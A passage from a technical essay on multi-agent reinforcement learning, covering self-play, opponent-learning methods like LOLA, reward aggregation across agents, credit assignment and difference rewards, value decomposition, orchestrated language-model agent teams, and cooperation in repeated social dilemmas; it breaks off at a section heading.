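Developers often train an agent by self-play, with each new version learning to beat the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, this can go on forever without improvement. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, so the measured win rate stays at 100% even though the fourth version is identical to the first. Every version also loses every game to an opponent that always plays the move that beats it.

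This happens because "beats" is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock. The chart would be a fair measure in a game where beating a player always meant beating everyone that player could beat. Training against a pool of all earlier versions partly fixes the problem. No strategy beats an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors on average, so the fourth version would gain nothing by going back to rock. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning methods in game theory, each player responds to the average of the others' past play. But Yongacoglu and colleagues note that proofs of its convergence usually cover only games with special structure.

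Whether an agent has improved thus depends on what it is for. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers were pursuing several distinct agendas without separating them. A procedure for computing an equilibrium, a model of how people learn, and an agent meant to earn as much reward as possible against the opponents it meets need different tests, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) praised their account but replied that, from the viewpoint of AI, multiagent learning is broader than its game-theoretic formulation.

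*Reward is enough* explains convincingly how a single agent can do well among others, but it does not predict the outcome when a designer releases a hundred such agents.

### Predicting other learners

A defender of the premise can reply that a capable agent would expect the other agents to keep learning. If another agent follows a known learning rule and its current parameters are visible, the first agent can include those parameters in the state, which turns the problem back into an MDP. This becomes difficult when the other agent does the same, because each must then predict an agent that is predicting it.

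A Bayesian agent starts with a list of policies the other agent might have and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities as it watches the other agent, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) summarises the main result, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1993. In a repeated game, Bayesian agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gave the others' true policies a positive probability from the start. This condition is called a grain of truth.

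The grain of truth condition, which requires each agent to give some probability to the policy the other actually follows, is hard to satisfy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that works, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has a list of policies the other might follow. The list contains "cooperate until round *t* or until the other defects, then defect for ever", for every *t*, and the policy that cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these the other follows, its best response is also on the list. Two such agents end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some round on. If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the best response may be a policy that isn't on it.

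Adding the missing policy does not reliably solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the addition changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing from the first agent's list, and each further addition can have the same effect. Listing every policy that a computer could carry out does not help either. Ng and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian agent with beliefs over all computable policies is not itself computable, so if two such agents met, neither would have the other's policy on its list.

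Leike and colleagues avoided this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which can lead to paradox. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half of the time, and the rules permit either answer when the probability equals *p*.

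The class of policies that a program can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable policy and the best responses of Bayesian agents with beliefs over the whole class. So every agent has a grain of truth, even about agents as powerful as itself. The oracle is "limit computable", which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers, though nobody can tell when it has. The result therefore proves consistency but does not provide a practical method.

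A grain of truth is also not enough if the agents have to learn the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game, for rewards of 1 and 0. One repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the other always shows heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Either could win every round by changing its policy. Neither does, because each began with a strong belief that deviating would probably bring a reward of 0 for ever, and it can't discover that this is wrong without deviating.

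Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one possible environment at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. This randomness makes the agent explore enough that Leike and colleagues could prove convergence to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable environment, known or not. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the solution further and uses it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

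Even with perfect prediction, more than one outcome is possible. In the small prisoner's dilemma example, lasting cooperation and lasting defection are both equilibria, and the agents' initial beliefs determine which one they reach.

### Shaping other learners

An agent that can predict another's learning can also try to steer it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner improves its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the other agent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the other agent has taken one ordinary learning step. The update is

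θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂)

where δ is the agent's own step size and η the one it assumes for the other. The first added term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the first agent's return changes with the second agent's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's parameters affect the direction in which the second will learn. Their product tells the first agent how to change so that the other learns something useful to it.

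In matching pennies, the extra term lowers *p* by 8δηx. This pulls the first player towards one half, because a player who leans towards heads teaches the other to exploit it. The second player is pulled in the same way. If both use a step size of η throughout, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴. For η = 0.05 this factor is about 0.96, compared with 1.04 without the extra term, so the players spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

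Foerster and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with agents that remembered only the last round. In each round, both agents received −1 if they both cooperated and −2 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. The table gives results for this game and repeated matching pennies, from 50 training runs per pairing with exact gradients.

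| | Two ordinary learners | Two LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: rate of tit-for-tat play | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: average reward per round | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Matching pennies: rate of equilibrium play | 0.0% | 98.8% |

When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, the rate of tit-for-tat play fell to 66.4%, and the average reward was −1.17. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.54. Both did better if the ordinary learner switched to LOLA. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents earned against each other, so a LOLA agent had no incentive to adopt that assumption in this game.

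The method was less reliable in the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behaviour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

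LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. They add that LOLA can push agents away from stable points where learning should settle. The regress is the same as in the Bayesian case, but LOLA stops it after one step. Other methods let one agent learn slowly while it watches many updates by a fast, ordinary learner. This removes the inconsistency, but only by giving the two agents different roles.

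### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues take the regress as a sign that the usual boundary between agent and environment is misplaced. If others form beliefs about an agent, an accurate model of the world must include the agent itself. Their "embedded" agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations. The researchers also prove that there exists an idealised predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor.

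Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Suppose it plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the rewards 3, 1, 5 and 0, and believes that the copy makes the same choice with probability *c*. Its expected reward is 3*c* given that it cooperates, and *c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 − 4*c* given that it defects. Cooperation is better if *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

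This reasoning conflicts with standard game theory, in which the agent should defect because its choice does not cause the copy's choice and defecting earns more reward whatever the copy does. The disagreement is between evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate, and causal decision theory, which evaluates it by what it would cause. Under both theories the agent should maximise its expected reward, but they calculate that expectation differently. A scalar reward cannot determine which calculation is right, because both use the same four reward values.

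Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of others. Relying on subjective beliefs is a limitation, because an agent may never learn what would have followed from an action it doesn't take and so can keep a mistaken belief about that action. Agents reach the objective version of the equilibrium only under further conditions.

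### Inferring the other player during play

Several members of the same Google team found that far simpler agents could learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small recurrent networks on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents received a reward of 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the other lost 1. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed players with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. It received the whole game so far as input, but no label identifying which kind of opponent it had.

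The networks learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard actor–critic method and a new method that plans with a learned model. As *Reward is enough* recommends, each actor–critic agent maximised its own return and treated the other as part of the environment.

Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to work out its opponent's policy within a game and adapt to it. This fast adaptation let other agents exploit it. When they froze that agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned extortion, which means drawing the other into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. Two extortionists trained against each other then pushed one another towards cooperation. In the full experiment, every network both adapts quickly within a game and learns slowly, across games, to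 exploit agents that adapt.

The result depended on the training conditions. The networks ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, and also when the researchers gave them the opponent's identity at the start of each game, because they no longer needed to infer it. When two actor–critic extortionists trained against each other, they at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point. These results come from one game with two actions, so they are weak evidence about larger settings. But the payoffs were identical in every condition, and changing the training partners, or adding a label that identified them, was enough to turn cooperation into defection.

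## One shared reward for a team

If every agent in a Markov game receives the same reward, no agent can gain at another's expense, and the joint policy (one policy for each agent) with the highest expected return is best for all of them. Maximising expected return then defines success again, as it did for the can-collecting robot. But somebody has to define the shared reward, which is hard if the agents serve people who want different things, and the agents then have to learn the best joint policy from that reward.

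### Adding up rewards

If one designer builds a team, such as a fleet of can-collecting robots, for a single purpose, the shared reward is the designer's own. But the reward for a household robot that serves a married couple has to combine two people's preferences.

The obvious method is to add the rewards. Suppose outcome X gives the first agent a return of 4 and the second a return of 1, while outcome Y gives each of them 2. X has the higher total, 5 to 4. But preferences determine a reward only up to scale, so tripling the second agent's reward describes the same preferences. Y then has the higher total, with 2 + 6 = 8 to X's 4 + 3 = 7. A designer could rescale each agent's returns to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, but that is also a judgement, because it gives an agent with little at stake as much influence as one with a great deal at stake.

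The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group has to add its members' utilities if it accepts a few assumptions. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in terms of value functions. Each member's preferences, and the group's, must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The group must also be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's value is then a weighted sum of the members' values plus a constant:

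V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

An example shows why the assumptions require a weighted sum. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents gets 4 and which gets nothing. Each agent expects 2, so each is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 2 each, and the group must be indifferent as well. By the axioms, the group's value for the toss is the average of its values for the two unequal outcomes. A weighted sum gives both options the same value, 2w₁ + 2w₂. Multiplying the two returns does not, because it gives 4 for the guaranteed outcome and 0 for each unequal outcome, so the toss is also worth 0.

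A designer who cares about equality might prefer the certain outcome, even though neither agent does, because the toss always leaves one agent with nothing. Such a designer has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

The theorem does not specify the weights. In the example with X and Y, the weighted sum favours X as long as w₂ is less than twice w₁, but the assumptions don't determine whether it is. They also allow negative weights, which Pitis accepts because a group might reasonably want the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. A stronger assumption, that the group prefers an option whenever some member prefers it and none objects, makes all the weights positive but does not fix their sizes.

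*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) examines a related objection by the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent only a ranking, whereas adding up people's well-being requires numbers that measure how well off they are. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails if they do not.

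### Agents that discount differently

Even if the agents agree on weights, the weighted sum can rank the same options differently over time when their discount factors differ. Suppose agent 1's discount factor is 0.9, agent 2's is 0.5, and the weights are equal. The team can give agent 1 a reward of 0.8 or agent 2 a reward of 1. If the reward comes today, the sum is higher if agent 2 gets it. If it comes tomorrow, the two options are worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 today, so the sum is higher if agent 1 gets it. When tomorrow arrives, the sum is again higher if agent 2 gets it.

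No Markov reward with a single discount factor can reproduce this reversal, because a one-step delay would multiply the values of both options by the same number. Pitis proves a general version. Suppose the team values a plan at w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, and the plan starts one step later. Each agent discounts the plan by its own factor, so the plan contributes w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. With a single factor γ, it would contribute γw₁V₁ + γw₂V₂. If both weights are nonzero, the two expressions agree for every plan only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ.

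The conflict can also arise within a single agent that has two objectives. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
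| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But an agent that adds up the values again tomorrow faces the same table and puts off work once more, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. Tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state.

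This makes the agent consistent because the first day's plan binds every later day. The weight of play relative to work falls to about 0.3% after ten steps. If the two objectives belonged to two people, the impatient one would soon have almost no influence. Pitis therefore also considers letting the weights return gradually to their starting values, which gives up some consistency. A designer who can impose one discount factor on everyone avoids the problem, so it mainly affects machines that serve several people.

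### One controller for the whole team

When a team has a shared Markov reward and every agent can see the full state, a central controller faces an ordinary MDP in which each action is a joint action, specifying what every agent does. Amato (2024) notes in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the solution is easy to distribute, because each agent can look up its own part of the best joint action.

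The difficulty is the number of joint actions. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, to choose from in every state. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) argued in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that a single learner could not search so many possibilities and that large systems should have many learners, each controlling a small part.

A central learner can also fail with only two agents. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018) found that on several simple maze tasks, a central learner used one player and left the other idle, which the paper calls the "lazy agent" problem. Once the first player had a useful policy, the second player's exploratory moves got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so the learner discouraged the second player from exploring.

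### The penalty game

When agents learn separately, each observes the shared reward but learns values only for its own actions. This can go wrong even in a small game where two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the number in the table.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| **First plays B** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **First plays C** | −20 | 0 | 10 |

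A central controller that tries all nine joint actions finds the two that give a reward of 10. Separate learners average over their partner's actions. If both begin by choosing at random, actions A and C each give an average reward of (10 + 0 − 20)/3 = −3.3, while B gives 1.3. Both agents therefore move towards B and settle on a reward of 4.

Once both agents play B, neither has a reason to switch. If the partner plays B on nine moves in ten and a random action on the other, B earns 3.7 on average and A earns −0.3. A and C would look better than B at the start only if the penalty were smaller than 6. Both playing A would also be stable if the agents reached it, so which outcome they settle on depends on where they start.

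This is a failure of coordination, since the agents' interests never conflict. As Sunehag and colleagues recount, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed in 1998 that independent Q-learners could fail in a game of this size, with two agents that each had three actions. The learners could not distinguish a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment.

One remedy is for agents to be optimistic and judge each action by the best reward it has ever brought. An optimistic agent would value A and C at 10 and B at 4. This works badly when rewards are partly random, because one lucky result can make a poor action look good indefinitely. It also doesn't settle whether to play A or C, and a mismatch carries a penalty of 20. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating a common-reward game as an MDP over joint actions preserves the best achievable value but loses information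 about which of several best joint actions each agent will select.

### When each agent sees only part of the state

Often no agent can see the full state. Two delivery robots in different corridors, for example, may each see only what is nearby. The standard model here is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which the agents share a reward but each acts only on its own observations. Because one observation may reveal little, an agent's policy generally has to depend on everything it has observed so far.

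The number of such policies grows extremely fast. The table applies Amato's counting formula to two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations.

| Steps | Possible histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

Even for algorithms that avoid trying every policy, the worst case is very hard. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size. With one agent and partial observations, the problem is in PSPACE, and Amato describes the effort as essentially exponential. With several agents, it is NEXP-complete and takes essentially doubly exponential effort. Unlike the hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium, this result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, because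 mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in NEXP.

Agents that share a reward have one advantage over agents in general games, because no opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. Amato notes that a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy in which no agent randomises, although that policy is difficult to find.

### Which agent earned the reward?

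In practice most teams learn by trial and error, and each agent has to work out how much it contributed to the shared reward. Sutton and Barto discuss this credit assignment problem in their chapter on neuroscience. They imagine a network of neuron-like units, each a reinforcement learning agent, that all receive the same signal, as they might if dopamine neurons broadcast a single error. Each unit only slightly affects the reward, and the influence of all the others acts as noise in its reward signal.

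Such a team can still learn if each unit keeps varying its actions and remembers recent ones so that it can connect them with later rewards. Ronald Williams proved in 1992 that when every unit uses the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, the team follows the gradient of its average reward, and the units don't need to communicate with each other.

However, the gradient may not lead to the best joint policy. In the penalty game, it leads from random play to B. Learning is also slow, especially in large teams. Suppose 101 agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the team's reward is the sum of their choices. One agent's choice changes the reward by 1, while the other 100 choices make it vary with a standard deviation of 5. The agent needs about 400 trials before the difference in average reward between its two actions is twice the typical error in its estimate of that difference. With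 401 agents, it needs about 1,600.

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, analyse the same effect in modern policy-gradient methods. An agent trained to maximise the whole team's reward has to estimate its effect on every teammate's reward, and each estimate adds error to the update. The paper describes the variance of the update as growing roughly linearly with team size. That is right if the errors are uncorrelated, but if they all rise and fall together, the paper's bound grows with the square of the team size.

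Their remedy is to update each agent without the rewards of teammates it does not affect. A neural network learns to predict each agent's future reward from everyone's actions, and it learns how much weight to give each teammate. If the prediction for one agent hardly depends on another agent's action, the second agent's update can leave out the first agent's reward. The method needed less experience and got better results than several leading alternatives on tasks that included the video game StarCraft II. Another version works when the environment gives only one reward for the whole team.

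### Difference rewards

Another way to remove the noise is to give each agent its own reward, calculated from the team's. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) requires this reward to be aligned and learnable. It is aligned if an action that raises the agent's reward also raises the team's, and learnable if it depends mostly on the agent's own action. The team reward is perfectly aligned, but in a large team it is hard to learn from.

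A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, c)

Agent *i*'s reward is Dᵢ = G(*a*) − G(*a*₋ᵢ, *c*), where G is the team's reward, *a* is the joint action, and (*a*₋ᵢ, *c*) is the same joint action with agent *i*'s action replaced by a fixed default *c*, such as doing nothing. The agent's action does not affect the second term, so when the agent changes its action, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount. Dᵢ is therefore aligned with the team's reward. In the coin-tossing team, the subtraction removes everyone else's choices and leaves the agent's own 0 or 1, so the agent needs to try each action only once.

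Suppose two agents can each cover one of two sites. The team earns 10 if at least one agent covers the first site and 4 if at least one covers the second. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would earn if that agent were absent. The table compares difference rewards with splitting each site's value equally among the agents there.

| Positions | Team reward | Difference rewards | Shares |
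|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the first site | 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| First agent at the first site, second at the second | 14 | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| Both at the second site | 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When both agents are at the first site, either could leave without lowering the team's reward, so each has a difference reward of 0. If one moves to the second site, its difference reward rises to 4 and the team's reward rises from 10 to 14. If agents at the same site instead split its reward equally, each gets 5 at the first site and would get only 4 by moving, so both stay and the second site remains uncovered.

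The shares in this example are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley derived from a few axioms as a way to divide a group's earnings. One axiom, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the total. Difference rewards do not satisfy it, since two rewards of 0 do not add up to 10. This would be a serious defect in a method for paying people from a fixed budget, but training rewards do not have to add up to a fixed total.

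*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley's axioms to the value functions that agents learn, rather than using them to divide the reward directly. It studies teams in which the designer controls only some members. Its two methods learned faster and worked better with unfamiliar teammates than the algorithms they extend. In some settings, relaxing the axioms worked better still, and one of the methods drops the efficiency axiom.

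Equal shares also lead to overcrowding. Wolpert and Tumer report success with designed rewards in variants of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people choose when to visit a popular bar. Suppose 48 people each choose one of two nights, and the total enjoyment on a night with *x* people is 10*x* × e^(−x/6), which is highest at six people.

If each person's reward is an equal share of that night's enjoyment, everyone prefers the emptier night. People keep moving until 24 attend each night, and the total enjoyment is only 8.8. The best arrangement has six people on one night and 42 on the other, for a total of 22.5. Difference rewards keep this arrangement stable because a person on the crowded night lowers its total by 0.06, but would lower the other night's total by 0.27 by moving there. The higher total comes at the expense of the 42 people on the crowded night, which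 is acceptable for software agents that share a goal but would need to be justified if the agents were people.

Tumer and Agogino tested difference rewards in a grid where agents representing Mars rovers collected tokens of different values. Agents given difference rewards did significantly better than agents given a team reward or a reward for the tokens they collected themselves, regardless of how the tokens were initially arranged. In earlier work on routing data through a network, rewards of this kind tripled performance compared with the conventional shortest-path method.

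Difference rewards require an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent. A designer with a simulator can calculate this, but a team in the real world may have to learn a model first. Difference rewards also cannot solve the penalty game, because subtracting a number that depends only on the partner's action doesn't change how an agent ranks its own actions, so B is still the best response to B. According to Tumer and Agogino, the Nash equilibria of an aligned system are local maxima of the team's reward, and a local maximum can be far below the highest one.

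### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition avoids the need to ask what would have happened without an agent. Sunehag and colleagues train one network for each agent and assume that the team's Q-value is approximately a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here hᵢ is what agent *i* has observed and aᵢ is its action. During training, the method adds up the agents' outputs, compares the sum with the team's reward plus the predicted future value, and uses the error to adjust all the networks. Nobody has to specify how much each agent contributed. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with its own highest output, because the sum is largest when every term is largest. Ten robots with five actions each compare only 50 numbers instead of nearly ten million.

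Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks in small mazes. Designs that split the value among the agents clearly outperformed both independent learners and central control.

The price is that a sum cannot represent every team reward. If the agents in the penalty game try all nine joint actions equally often, the sum that fits the results best gives these estimates:

| Joint action | True reward | Estimate from the sum |
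|---|---|---|
| Both play A, or both play C | 10 | −4.9 |
| Both play B | 4 | 4.4 |
| One plays A, the other C | −20 | −4.9 |
| One plays B, the other A or C | 0 | −0.2 |

The sum gives A the same score whether the partner plays A or C, although one result is the best and the other is the worst. The agents choose B again, even though they trained together. QMIX, a well-known successor, allows any function that rises whenever one agent's value rises. It can represent more games, but not this one, because it still requires each agent's ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever the partner does. Methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX relax this restriction further.

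### Teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same ideas to teams of language models. Typically, an orchestrator model divides a task among sub-agents that search, write code or check results, and combines their answers. The team often receives one reward for the final answer. If a sub-agent finds the right fact but the orchestrator misreports it, a method that gives every model the same credit discourages the sub-agent's search as well as the orchestrator's mistake.

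Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed 84 works on such teams and related topics up to May 2026. Of those that assign credit at an identifiable level, 23 assign it to whole agents, ten to roles, eight to the orchestrator, five to turns of conversation and two to single messages. Only one estimates how the result would have changed if one message had been different, which is the idea behind difference rewards. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

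Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public case of a company training such a team by reinforcement learning. According to Zhang, it can run up to 100 sub-agents, and its successor, K2.6, up to 300. Public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents working in parallel but do not disclose whether the companies train the coordination itself.

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains that only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as observations, so the orchestrator faces a single-agent problem again. The Kimi Team avoids training all the agents together because joint training is unstable and credit is ambiguous, since a right or wrong final answer does not show which sub-agents did their part well.

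Even then, a reward for the final answer was not enough. The orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, a failure that the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. They therefore added two terms:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. On its own, it would encourage the orchestrator to create many for no purpose, so the second term adds reward when sub-agents complete their tasks. During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, which leaves only the reward for performance. Like the novelty bonus for Sorg's worm-seeking bird, the extra terms help the agent learn something the designer does not value in itself.

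The Kimi Team also limits the number of steps on the slowest path rather than the total number of steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Dividing the same 52 steps of work as evenly as possible among the three sub-agents would reduce this to 19. The orchestrator therefore benefits from dividing work well, but not from creating sub-agents that save no time.

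On searches that require many separate pieces of information, the team scored 79.0% and a single agent scored 72.8%. The score combines how many of the required items were found with how many of the answers were right. The team also finished up to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare a team with one agent, so they are not evidence that freezing the sub-agents works better than training them all.

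Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to follow the orchestrator's instructions better, and the orchestrator can learn only the best response to their fixed behavior. In the penalty game, an agent with a frozen partner that always plays B would learn to play B, and the team's reward would never exceed 4.

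## Social dilemmas: when each agent maximises its reward and all do worse

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if none did. Agents that share a reward don't face this conflict because none can gain at another's expense, though they can still fail to coordinate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. If it is played once, defecting is the best response to whatever the other agent does. If it is repeated, defecting is no longer always the best response, because each agent can base its next move on what the other did before.

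### How patient the agents must be

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma again and again with the rewards used earlier: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Both use a policy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, a return of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 5 once and at most 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore a best response when

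3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the discount factor must be at least 1/2. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the lone defector's reward, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the reward for mutual defection.

Tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last move, so it answers one defection with only one defection. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent facing it is in an MDP with two states. If the agent follows a fixed rule for each state, it can take only three courses from the start: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defection and cooperation.

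| Behaviour against tit-for-tat | Return | At γ = 0.6 | At γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − γ) | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5/(1 − γ²) | 7.81 | 13.89 |

The alternating agent earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds it gets 5 where a cooperator gets 3 + 3γ, so alternating is better than cooperating whenever γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6, permanent defection does worse than cooperation, but an agent can still exploit tit-for-tat every other round because tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after a single cooperative move. A milder punishment therefore needs a higher γ to sustain cooperation.

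If the discount factor is the chance that another round follows, a threshold of 1/2 means two rounds on average, and 2/3 means three. The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it whatever had happened before, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round. The same reasoning would lead them to defect in every earlier round too.

### The folk theorem

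Cooperation is only one of the outcomes that repetition makes possible. An agent in this game can always secure 1 per round by defecting, and the other agent can hold it to 1 by defecting too, so 1 is its punishment level. Whenever some mixture of the game's outcomes would give each agent an average payoff above its punishment level, some equilibrium gives the agents those same average payoffs, provided they are patient enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved this version of the folk theorem in 1986. The theorem assumes that everyone sees all past actions and a shared random signal, and that the agents' payoffs can vary independently enough for the possible combinations to fill an area when there are two agents.

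Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose both agents cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 4 per round and the second 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the second agent does best by following it at any discount factor of 0.85 or more, because departing would leave it with 1 per round afterwards. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the first agent's average can reach 4.33 while the second gets 1.01.

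We can therefore infer very little about what two agents did from a report that they reached an equilibrium of the repeated game. Their behaviour depends more on other parts of the design than on the rewards. Two agents without memory cannot punish defection, so their only equilibrium is mutual defection, but agents that remember the last move can play tit-for-tat. If agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the reason may simply be that γ has crossed the threshold of 1/2. The learning rule and its starting point determine which of the equilibria allowed by memory and γ the agents reach.

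Garrido-Merchán recounts a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who showed that a player whose chance of cooperating depends only on the last round can fix the ratio between the two players' gains above the mutual-defection payoff, whatever the opponent does. An extortionist fixes this ratio in its own favour, so an opponent that learns to maximise its own return raises the extortionist's return by more than its own.

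### Gathering and Wolfpack

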